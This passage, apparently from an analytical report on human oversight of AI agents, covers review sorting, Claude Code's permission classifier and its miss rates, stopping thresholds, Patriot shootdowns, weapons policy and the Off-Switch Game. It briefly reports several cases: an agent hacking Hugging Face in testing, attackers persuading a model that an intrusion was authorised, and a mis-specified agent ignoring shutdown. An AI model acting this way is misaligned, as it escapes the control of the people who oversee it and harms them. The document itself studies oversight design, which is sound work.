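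Suppose she would forbid one announcement in ten. If q is 95%, silence lowers the chance that she would have objected from 10% to about 0.5%, which is good evidence of consent. Now suppose that nine in ten announcements reach her, she understands eight in ten of those, and she has time to answer seven in ten of the ones she understands. Together, these figures make q about one half, and silence lowers the chance only to about 5%. If she is asleep, q is zero and silence leaves the chance at 10%.

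A person who answers an announcement with an acknowledgement such as Marquet's "Very well" may not have understood it. An announcement like "Running cleanup script on store 4" gives her very little to object to. A useful announcement specifies what will change, what can't be undone, and when the action will start.

The supervisor must also choose what happens when no acknowledgement comes. Burak Oktenli, in an essay for the Modern War Institute, argues that a military system should pause for a fixed time before a high-stakes action and abort if it has not received authority. Claude Code similarly denies an action by default when Anthropic's server is supposed to check it but returns no verdict, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

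This default assumes that doing nothing is safe. That suits a missile strike or a database deletion, but not a watch officer with a tanker ahead, who has to turn whether or not the captain answers. Oktenli also holds that any action a system finishes before a human can intervene was, in practice, taken without authority. This seems too strong where a commander authorised that kind of action in advance, as Devitt suggests. The claim fairly describes a system that acts by default while its supervisor is only nominally "on the loop".

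### What sorting saves and what it costs

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and each review takes 15 seconds. Reviewing every action takes the supervisor 100 minutes a day. If she reviews only the riskiest 5 percent, she looks at 20 actions and spends 5 minutes. Over a working year of 250 days, she saves nearly 400 hours.

Saving this time adds no risk if the 5 percent includes every dangerous action. But suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, or 100 a year, and the sorting misclassifies 17% of those. Then 17 dangerous actions go ahead each year without anyone looking at them, and she saves about 23 hours for each one.

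The 17% is the miss rate of auto mode's full classifier at launch, and the figures for its fast filter give a rough idea of how much she would gain from a longer list.

| What she reviews | Actions a day | Minutes a day | Dangerous actions a year she never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Whatever the fast filter flags | about 34 | about 9 | about 7 |
| Whatever the full classifier flags | about 2 | under 1 | about 17 |

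Going from the shortest list to the middle one takes her about 34 more hours a year and catches about ten more dangers, at a little over three hours each. Reviewing everything takes about 380 hours more than the middle list and catches the last seven, at nearly 60 hours each. That is worth the time if one of the seven would wipe out the customer database, but not if all seven are misfiled documents, and the average hours per danger don't distinguish these cases. She does better to identify the few kinds of action that could be disastrous and review those every time, however harmless the filter rates them.

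These calculations overstate how well full review works, because they assume that she catches every danger she looks at. Suppose she misses 30% of dangers when she reviews 400 actions and 10% when she reviews 20. Full review then misses 30 dangers a year. Sorted review misses about 25, made up of the 17 that were misfiled and about eight of the other 83, so it is both quicker and safer. At these rates, it remains safer unless more than about 22% of dangers are misfiled. The 30% and 10% are invented, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment did far worse than either.

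She will learn little from spot checks about how good the sorting is. If she samples ten of the 380 unreviewed actions each day, she will find one of the 17 misfiled dangerous actions about every two years. She would find out much sooner by testing the sorter on examples known to be dangerous.

### How Claude Code divides actions

Claude Code lets its user choose a permission mode, which sets what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24, 2026, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) described it the same day as an alternative to skipping permissions altogether. Auto mode is now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions. The main modes that keep permission checks on compare as follows.

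| Mode | What happens | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The agent asks before most edits, commands and network access | Approval before action |
| Plan | The agent investigates and proposes, and edits wait until the user approves the plan | Approval before action, once for the whole plan |
| Accept edits | The agent edits project files freely, and the user looks over the changes later | Report after action, for edits |
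| Auto | A classifier checks the riskier actions before they run | Approval before action, with a machine as approver |
| Don't ask | The program refuses anything that would otherwise need a question | Advance authorisation only |

None of these is strictly command by negation, because the agent doesn't announce each action and wait for an objection. Users can also write rules that allow particular actions, deny them or make the agent ask first, and a deny rule applies in every mode.

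In auto mode, the program applies the user's own rules before it automatically allows file reads and project edits or sends any action to the classifier. There are a few exceptions to this automatic approval, for sensitive files and for reads outside the project. Anthropic justifies automatically allowing project edits on the grounds that they are reversible, since the user can review them through version control.

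The classifier's default lists follow much the same considerations as the sorting procedure. It blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live production systems, grants of access rights, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began. It allows the agent to delete the exact jobs that it created earlier in the same session. The last two entries reflect familiarity, because the agent has good reason to know what the things it created are for. The lists have also changed since launch, when the rules treated pushing code straight to a project's main branch as a way of skipping review. The current rules allow it by default, but any protection on the branch itself still applies.

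To lift a block, a user must name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and her approval normally covers only that action. If she says "don't push" (meaning don't upload the code), the classifier enforces this until she lifts it, even if the agent decides that a condition she set has been met. However, the classifier finds such instructions by rereading the conversation, and the program may drop them when it condenses the history of a long session. Anthropic therefore advises using a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

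Work usually continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session the program goes back to asking the user. A needless stop therefore causes little disruption, so the designers can accept more of them.

Anthropic has published several error rates, which measure different things:

| Test material | Result |
|---|---|
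| 10,000 real actions by staff using Claude Code, at launch | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real cases of an agent overreaching, at launch | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, at launch | Missed 5.7% |
| Attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |

The Apollo figures come from attacks designed to find weak spots, so they don't predict the miss rate in ordinary work. Anthropic never saw some of the attacks in that comparison, which makes it less likely that the classifier had merely learned to recognize the test attacks.

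Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to their work, and an AI model graded the harm. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't measure how many blocks were unnecessary.

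Auto mode replaces human approval for medium-risk actions, but Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Rules and statements of intent

Permission settings only work for actions that someone has described. The agent needs guidance for the rest, which a supervisor can write as rules or as statements of intent. Anyone can check whether the agent followed a rule such as "Ask before paying more than $5,000", but that rule wouldn't stop it from paying a fraudulent invoice for $4,000. A statement of intent such as "Pay our regular suppliers on time and don't get us cheated" covers that invoice, provided the agent recognises the fraud.

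OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec about how its models should behave. It revised the document on October 29, 2026, and in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* the company explains that models need to understand human intentions so that they can use judgement where instructions run out. The new version puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several of its examples:

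- The user has authorised the agent to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, the agent must stop anyway.
- Before booking a business trip to London, the agent proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours to finish the job. It must not go beyond these limits, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.
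- The user wants a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The agent may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

The examples suggest combining the two kinds of guidance by letting the agent use the purpose behind a rule to do less than the rule permits, but not more. The invoice was within the limit, but the purpose ruled it out. The agent also may not buy a $4,300 fare, which is over the limit, even if it fits the purpose of the trip perfectly. If the agent misjudges the purpose when it holds back a payment, the firm pays a bill late, but if it misjudges the purpose when it exceeds a limit, it spends money that nobody authorised.

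An agent that doubted the purpose of everything would ask questions constantly. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) usefully narrows the questions by telling the model to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask about those where appropriate. Asking is unnecessary when every sensible reading of a request leads to the same action.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody foresaw. The other mistake is to privately decide what someone "really" wants, which replaces the user's judgement with the model's. Under the Spec, the model may point out what the user might regret, but must not treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has made. The Spec also strictly requires the model to treat the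 side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. OpenAI has reason to want this rule. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions that the company had disclosed that one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, which loosens the document slightly because a user can explicitly override it. Thezvi regrets the demotion, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already authorise.

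CNA describes the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models as a set of principles that guide the model's behaviour. thezvi finds that it emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec keeps to principles and rules of action. Guidance about character may apply to more situations that nobody foresaw, but a supervisor can't check a single payment against a virtue. Anthropic evidently doesn't rely on character alone, since Claude Code also has deny rules and a long list of actions to block.

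Neither document guarantees anything by itself. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Oktenli adds that an adversary who can shape what a model reads can often get it to drop its restraint. In 2025, state-linked attackers got a model to carry out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations by convincing it that the work was an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli concludes that a mechanism outside the model should make the binding check. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, have built a prototype that works this way. The designer declares what the application may do, including when it must pause for a person, and separate software enforces the declaration whatever the agents decide. Written guidance can then shape what the agent attempts, while the outside check limits the damage when the agent misunderstands that guidance.

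### When harmless steps add up

These approaches classify actions one at a time, but Oktenli objects that harm often comes from the sequence. Moving somewhere, scanning something and opening something may each be permissible but together amount to an attack. Similarly, an office agent that may pay any invoice below $5,000 can spend nearly $100,000 in 20 payments without breaking its rule.

An operator can respond by limiting totals as well. The program keeps a running total of money spent, records deleted or messages sent, and the agent must ask before any action that would exceed the limit. The London trip, for example, has one budget for flights, hotel and everything else. ChatGPT Wallet, a feature that lets OpenAI's agents buy things, combines both kinds of check. According to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*, users can set spending limits and must also approve each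 purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. An agent shouldn't treat a limit on the total as permission to use it up. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* advises users to tell their assistants this, because someone who sets a $100 budget for a coffee maker may only want to compare prices.

Limits on sequences make permission for one step depend on the steps before it. An agent might be allowed to read confidential files and to email outsiders, but once it has read a confidential file, it must ask before emailing anyone outside the firm. Similarly, Claude Code's classifier evaluates a chain of commands as a single action and checks a script's contents before the agent runs it. It also checks work that the agent delegates to a second agent, both when the task goes out and when the results come back. Under a similar principle in the new Model Spec,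 a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly.

These limits answer much of the objection but not all of it. Someone has to choose which quantity to count, and the harm may build up in one that nobody chose. The count also has to cover every agent working for the same supervisor, or ten agents could together do ten times what the limit allows. A limit on totals also causes needless stops on busy days, when the agent is doing more of what the supervisor wanted.

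Some sequences of actions do harm by narrowing the choices left at the end, even if they don't use up any quantity. Elise Annett and James Giordano make this argument about weapons in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. Before a person gets to approve a strike, the system may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so she can only accept or refuse what is left. If she approves every step instead, she loses the speed she wanted. Annett and Giordano propose building the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights, and they sketch some mathematics for this, but they offer no test of whether it works.

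A simpler remedy is for the operator to ask the supervisor to approve its plan while the alternatives are still open. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people give plans more thought than single steps, although plans may also be wrong more often. The operator should ask again before departing from the approved plan in a way that changes its cost, its targets or what someone could later undo.

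## Deciding when to step in, and whether there is time

Sorting determines which actions the supervisor sees. She must then decide whether to stop each one, usually without knowing for certain that it is dangerous. She will often be too late if she waits for proof, but stopping everything that looks odd would defeat the purpose of automating the work. How likely the danger has to be before she steps in depends on how much harm would come from stopping a safe action or allowing a dangerous one.

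### The stopping threshold

Suppose a needless stop costs C, a danger that nobody stops costs L, and a stop always works. Let p be the probability that the action is dangerous. Then:

- expected cost of stopping = (1 − p) × C
- expected cost of letting it run = p × L

She should stop the action when stopping costs less on average, which works out as:

- stop when p > C / (C + L)

Suppose an agent is about to run a cleanup script. Stopping it needlessly would waste $500 of work, and letting it delete the wrong files would cost $50,000. The operator should stop the script if the chance that it will delete the wrong files is above 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. She should therefore stop a script that she thinks is 98% likely to be fine, even though this can feel like overreacting.

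Many stops come too late to prevent all of the harm. If a stop averts only a share s of the loss, the threshold becomes C / (C + sL). It rises to about 2% when stops avert half the loss and about 9% when they avert a tenth. If they avert nothing, stopping is never worth it. A supervisor who waits for better evidence can usually estimate p more accurately, but s shrinks in the meantime, so waiting is worthwhile only if she learns faster than the damage spreads.

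C includes any harm the stop itself does. Halting a script does little harm, but halting a car in the fast lane of a motorway may be as dangerous as letting it drive on. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. The formula also assumes that stopping a dangerous action causes no extra loss. For a factory that loses a shift's production whether or not the action was dangerous, the threshold is C / (sL), which is almost the same when C is small compared with L.

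Nobody knows these costs exactly, but only their ratio matters, and a rough estimate of it is often enough. If the true loss were $100,000, the threshold would be 0.5% instead of 1%, and an action with a 4% chance of being dangerous should still be stopped. The formula is based on average losses, though, so a small firm that a $50,000 loss would bankrupt should use a lower threshold. A supervisor who ignores her customers' losses will stop too late.

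### What an alarm is worth

The supervisor also needs an estimate of p, which she often gets from a monitor that flags suspicious actions. If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones will raise nine true alarms and about 200 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is then 9 / 209, or about 4%.

When only 0.1% of actions are dangerous, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it catches 90% of the dangerous actions. People tend to expect most alarms to be real because they overlook how rare dangerous actions are. An alarm is still informative here, because it raises the chance of danger from 0.1% to 4%. An action that the monitor passes has only about a 0.01% chance of being dangerous.

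In the cleanup example, the supervisor is right to stop an action with a 4% chance of being dangerous, because the threshold is 1%. If she ignored the alarms, the ten dangerous actions would cost $500,000. If she stops every flagged action, the 200 needless stops cost $100,000 and the one dangerous action the monitor missed costs $50,000, so she saves $350,000. She would be right to ignore the alarms only if each dangerous action cost less than about $11,000.

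The same monitor can be worth obeying in one job and not in another:

| How common danger is | True alarms per 10,000 actions | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Stop, if the threshold is 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 action in 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 200 | 4% | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 200 | 0.4% | No |

To decide whether to act on a monitor's alarms, a buyer needs to know how common danger is in her own work, as well as the detection rate and false-alarm rate that the vendor quotes.

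If the system can hold a flagged action for a few minutes, holding it is often better than cancelling it or letting it run. If each hold costs, say, $5, holding all 209 flagged actions costs about $1,000. This works if she can tell a real danger from a false alarm in a few minutes. It also assumes that she checks the 200th alarm as carefully as the first, which is unlikely after a long run of false alarms.

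### The time condition

A stop prevents the harm only if it takes effect first:

- time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time until the harm

The time available to step in starts running when the first sign of danger appears, even if nobody has seen it yet. A ship that appears 5 nautical miles away, closing at 30 knots, will arrive in ten minutes. If the watch officer takes a minute to notice it, the captain takes three to arrive and decide, and their own ship needs three to turn clear, they have three minutes to spare. If the other ship had first appeared at 3 miles, they would have been a minute too late.

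An AI agent may act several times a second. At four actions a second, it takes 60 actions while the supervisor spends 15 seconds reading an alert, and 2,400 in the ten minutes that the two ships had. The supervisor's chance to step in depends on the time between the first sign of trouble and the harmful action, so a fast agent is not always a problem. If an agent spends an hour preparing a faulty database change, she has an hour to notice, but the PocketOS agent's deletion took nine seconds.

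When an operator can't notice and stop an action before it does harm, she can either speed up the stop or delay the harm. An automatic check can detect a problem and halt the system within milliseconds, but she then has to rely on the check instead of her own judgement. She can also delay the action's effects. If an email program holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, or a cloud provider keeps deleted data for a week, the harm is postponed to a time when she may well be awake. Delaying every action would make the agent useless, so she should delay only those that could do serious harm.

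### How long masters need

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues measured how much time a person needs to take control of a merchant ship. They treated an ordinary ship as an autonomous system because, from the master's point of view, it runs itself until an officer calls. They wrote an online questionnaire with help from experienced mariners, and 47 masters completed it. Of these, 38 had answered emergency calls to the bridge, an average of about 11 times each.

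The masters estimated that in an emergency they need 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. In routine circumstances they take 6.1 minutes. They also described two particular calls:

| Call | Average time to take over | Average time available |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

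Some masters said they needed as long as ten minutes in an emergency, which is more than the average time available in the most stressful cases. Nine said they needed five minutes, in which a container ship doing 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles.

Experience made no difference to the estimates. Masters also took about as long to respond in their most stressful emergency as in their most recent one, presumably because a master hurries to the bridge for any emergency call and finds out how serious it is when he arrives. If so, the officer gains very little by stressing how serious an emergency is and has to call earlier instead. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that officers often fail to do this. Late calls would explain why masters found collision situations the most stressful, although they had probably resolved a great many of them.

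How a master learned about the situation also mattered. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's automatic messages and alarms. This is a concern for ships with no officer on watch, where the master would have only those messages and alarms to rely on.

All of these figures come from memory, and 47 is a tiny share of the world's masters. A master whose call came too late to prevent an accident may also be less willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. But the times include the walk to the bridge, which someone in a remote control room would not need. For people already at the controls, Wróbel and colleagues cite studies that suggest around 20 seconds or more.

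In the Fitzgerald collision, Crystal was about five and a half minutes from impact when it came within three nautical miles, the distance at which the captain required a report. An average master would have used three of those minutes before giving an order, leaving two and a half for the order and the ship's response. A supervisor can set a safer reporting distance by working backwards from the time needed. If she allows one minute for the officer, five for herself and three for the ship, she needs nine minutes, which at Crystal's closing speed is about five nautical miles.

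### Taking control for a while and giving it back

The threshold formula treats each action as independent, but an agent's mistakes may come in runs. For example, a coding agent might misread a failing test, edit the wrong file, and then be misled again by the result. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model supervision around this pattern, asking when a person should take over from an agent, how closely to check its work, and when to let it run alone again.

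They first looked for the pattern in records of 163 sessions of coding agents at work and 950 test runs in which agents faced competing goals and constraints. In both sets, a statistical model that used recent incidents predicted later ones better than a matched model that ignored them. The evidence is thin because the statistical model for the coding sessions was tested on only 52 incidents, whose labels were provisional.

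The supervision model borrows a tool that seismologists use for aftershocks, called a Hawkes process:

- current rate of incidents = baseline rate + a boost from each past incident, which fades with time

An incident is either a false belief about the project or an attempt by the agent to do something it can't or mustn't do, and each kind can set off the other. The supervisor chooses between two modes. In human mode, she directs the work with the AI's help and decides how much effort to spend on checking, which makes incidents less likely to set off others. In autonomous mode, the AI directs the work with only a small automatic safeguard. Her score rises with progress and the quality of the final result, and falls with running costs, checking, instability and each handover.

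Yan and colleagues then trained a switching policy by trial and error in a simulation. The policy could not see the true incident rates, only a record of past incidents that faded at 20 different speeds. Higher scores are better:

| Policy | Starting in autonomous mode | Starting in human mode |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best policy that knows everything | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Switching, with the record of incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
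| Switching, without the record | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Never switching | −98.1 | −96.0 |

Switching with the record beat both fixed arrangements and came close to the best possible score. Without the record, a supervisor who started in control did worse by switching than by staying in control, so switching is not an improvement in itself. The learning method also mattered, since the same record did not help two others that Yan and colleagues tried.

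For projects that started in autonomous mode, the best share of time under human control was under 1% when incidents rarely set off others, 46% at the standard setting, and 74% when incidents strongly triggered others. It also fell from 76% to 14% as the fixed cost of human control rose by two thirds. At the higher cost, there were more incidents and the finished work was worse, even though the policy was still doing what its score rewarded. If a company leaves other people's losses out of the score, the policy will hand control back too soon.

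Under the model, the supervisor should decide when to hand back control by how long ago the last incidents were, even if the work already looks good again, because the risk can outlast the visible damage. She should also wait for more than a slight advantage before switching. In the near-best policy, she starts to switch only when the other mode's advantage exceeds the handover fee, which prevents control from bouncing back and forth.

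As a made-up example, suppose an agent normally makes a serious error in 0.5% of its tasks, and an incident raises that rate by 8 percentage points, an increase that then halves every 30 minutes. A supervisor who lets the agent run alone only once the rate has fallen to 1% has to wait four halvings, or two hours. After two incidents in quick succession, she has to wait half an hour longer.

However, the fading is an assumption, and it may be wrong for AI agents. If a false belief stays in the text the agent is working from, time won't remove it. A period without problems in human mode is also weak evidence that the agent has recovered, because the supervisor was directing the work herself. She would learn more by finding the mistaken belief and checking that it is gone.

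The model also assumes that she sees every incident as it happens, and it leaves out emergencies. She controls how soon a takeover is likely to come, but not the exact moment. Even at the fastest setting, the average wait is 1/32 of the project's length, or 15 minutes in an eight-hour job. Yan and colleagues accept that a critical incident may need a different, immediate override.

### The Patriot shootdowns

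Air-defence crews have minutes or seconds to decide, and a wrong decision either way can kill people. Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can fire either on the crew's command or automatically. In this report, the machine is the operator and the crew supervises it, although the crew are called operators in military documents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

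The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on March 23. Patriot's computer classified it as a radar-homing missile, apparently heading for the battery. The crew checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received none, and fired. The British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had little information about the wider situation. Their training had also concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

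The second was a US Navy Hornet on April 2. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers into a ready state as a precaution, without meaning to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew had been relying on the launchers' standby setting to prevent a launch, and they did not realise when they released it that nothing else would.

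The threshold formula helps explain why a veto is hard to use here. A missed danger means firing on a friendly aircraft, and a needless stop means holding fire against a real missile, which might kill the crew. With harms of similar size, the threshold is around 50%, so the crew should overrule the computer only if they think it is more likely wrong than right. They will rarely conclude that from looking at the same screen.

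Knowing how rare real threats were might have led Patriot's operators to doubt an alarm. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties, which created millions of opportunities to mistake a friend for an enemy, but Patriot had engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Under those conditions, even a very low error rate makes a good share of the alarms false. Iraq's air force did not fly at all, so a radar-homing missile from one of its aircraft was very unlikely.

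### Whether a last-second veto helps

Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that a last-second human override is least reliable where the stakes are highest. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may carry explosives. They must judge whether any white van they meet is a threat from its movements, its timing and what is nearby. Santoro argues that if such clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and that if they aren't, the override depends on the intuition of someone tired and frightened.

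Santoro argues that if a situation is too new for a system trained on extensive data, a person under pressure will probably fail to handle it too. This is his answer to the usual objection that combat is too varied for any model. He wants commanders to set the threshold, meaning the balance between missed threats and harm to civilians, before the battle, as a matter of doctrine and law. Soldiers would then watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in what it attacks, and step in when they see one.

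The Tornado case supports part of this argument. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying radar-homing missiles covered types from all over the world and were much too broad for Iraq, and somebody could have narrowed them before the war. But the case also counts against the argument, because the Patriot crew had a minute to decide and would probably have saved the aircraft by waiting. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot had operated too automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, and recommended giving them more control.

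Santoro's case is strongest under his own condition that the person knows no more than the system does. A crew that can telephone an air base knows more. A person who is less accurate than the machine overall can also be useful if she catches some of its errors. And watching for systemic failure works only after several failures. The second of the two Patriot shootdowns came ten days after the first, when there was only one failure to learn from.

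A veto is worth having when the operator has information that the machine lacks and time to use it. An operator who lacks either will mostly confirm what the machine proposes and take the blame when it is wrong. Making the system hold fire unless somebody confirms, as Oktenli suggests, protects friendly aircraft but would not protect a battery that really is under attack.

### What US policy requires

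American rules leave this question open. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve each strike. In 2016, American diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

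The directive takes time pressure into account. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle are exempt from this review if a person supervises them and they select only objects, such as missiles, as targets. This exemption appears to cover systems like Patriot. All weapons must operate within the time and area their commanders intended, or else break off or request further instructions.

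That last rule matters when a commander approves an attack early because there will be no time later. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, or whether the commander's approval lapsed when the formation broke up. Having a person decide earlier gains time, but the facts behind the decision may change before the weapon acts.

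Officials sometimes describe the rules as stricter than they are. The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, but a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under it an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Military planners are also preparing for less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. In reply, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

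A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough for a proper analysis, and asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. The deadline passed in early September, and RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, citing the Washington Post, reports that no new version had appeared by the end of that month. The 2023 text still seems to be in force as of early December.

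Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* reports that American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons in September. One of the safeguards would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike.

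## Getting the operator to ask for help at the right moments

A supervisor can't stop what she doesn't know about, however well she has set her threshold. She can't watch every action, and an automatic monitor catches only the kinds of trouble it was designed to catch. For everything else, she depends on the operator to call her. The captain of USS Fitzgerald had full authority to take over his ship, but he couldn't use it because nobody called him.

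An operator that asks about everything also fails its supervisor, because the questions take up her time without showing her which actions need scrutiny. If it asks before all 400 of its daily actions, she has no reason to look harder at one than at another, but if it asks about only ten, she knows where to look.

The operator is often best placed to know when to ask for help, because it has just read the files or inspected the shelf. But it also needs a reason to ask, and an agent that scores points only for finishing the job has a reason not to, since the supervisor might say no.

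### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would do better, by its own goals, to let a person switch it off. In their model, a robot (the operator) has one action in mind. Its goal is to do whatever is best for a human (the supervisor), but it isn't sure how much the action is worth to her. It has three choices:

- **Act** at once, bypassing her.
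- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Defer**, by proposing the action and waiting. She then either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. If the supervisor always judges correctly, the choices are worth:

- acting = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- switching off = 0
- deferring = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Even though the robot is 80% sure that the action is good, it gains 6 by deferring instead of acting, which is the expected loss that the supervisor prevents (0.2 × 30). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

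Real supervisors make mistakes. If she errs at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, then:

- deferring = 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 30 = 8 − 14e

This beats acting as long as e is below 6/14, or about 43%. That is a generous allowance, but it shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Highest error rate at which deferring still pays |
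|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 43% |
| 90% | 6 | 25% |
| 95% | 8 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% confident, with good reason, does better to act without asking a supervisor who is wrong one time in twenty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But suppose the robot believes it is right 99% of the time and is actually right only 80% of the time. Its average payoff from acting without asking this supervisor is 2, when asking would have given it 7.3. Overconfidence does the most damage here because it stops the robot from asking when it is mistaken.

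They also analyse a more realistic human, whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve, then:

- benefit of deferring = (variance of the estimate × how strongly her approval responds to the action's value) − (size of the expected value × chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first part is what the robot gains because the operator does not use the switch at random. This gain grows when the robot is less certain and when the operator is better at telling good actions from bad ones. The second part is what the robot would lose if a random event, such as a lightning strike, triggered the switch.

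In simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. When a designer exaggerated that uncertainty so that the robot would always defer, the robot became less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from.

In the game, asking does not itself reduce the payoff. If each question reduces it by c, asking in the example is worthwhile only while 14e + c is less than 6, so a robot whose supervisor is wrong 10% of the time should ask only if c is less than 4.6. The captain in Turner's study who told his officers off for unnecessary calls was raising c. A developer who penalises an agent for each question during training does the same, and the agent may then ask less often than she intended.

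### Where the model's assumptions fail

The proof holds only if the robot is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programmer's mistake can prevent this. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the Off-Switch Game.) An agent can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In one copy of the agent out of ten, the programmer has typed a plus for a minus, so the agent calculates that the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about the human's wishes, but both possibilities look better than stopping whatever she says, so it ignores her order to shut down. These failures happen in 5% of cases. Averaged over all cases, the loss is 2.5, which is more than the best possible gain of 2.

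Carey compares this with an agent with a fixed instruction to obey shutdown orders. The human can then send it down the safe route and order it to stop if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. This fails if the agent finds a way around the shutdown button. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to make obedience depend on the calculation that may contain the error.

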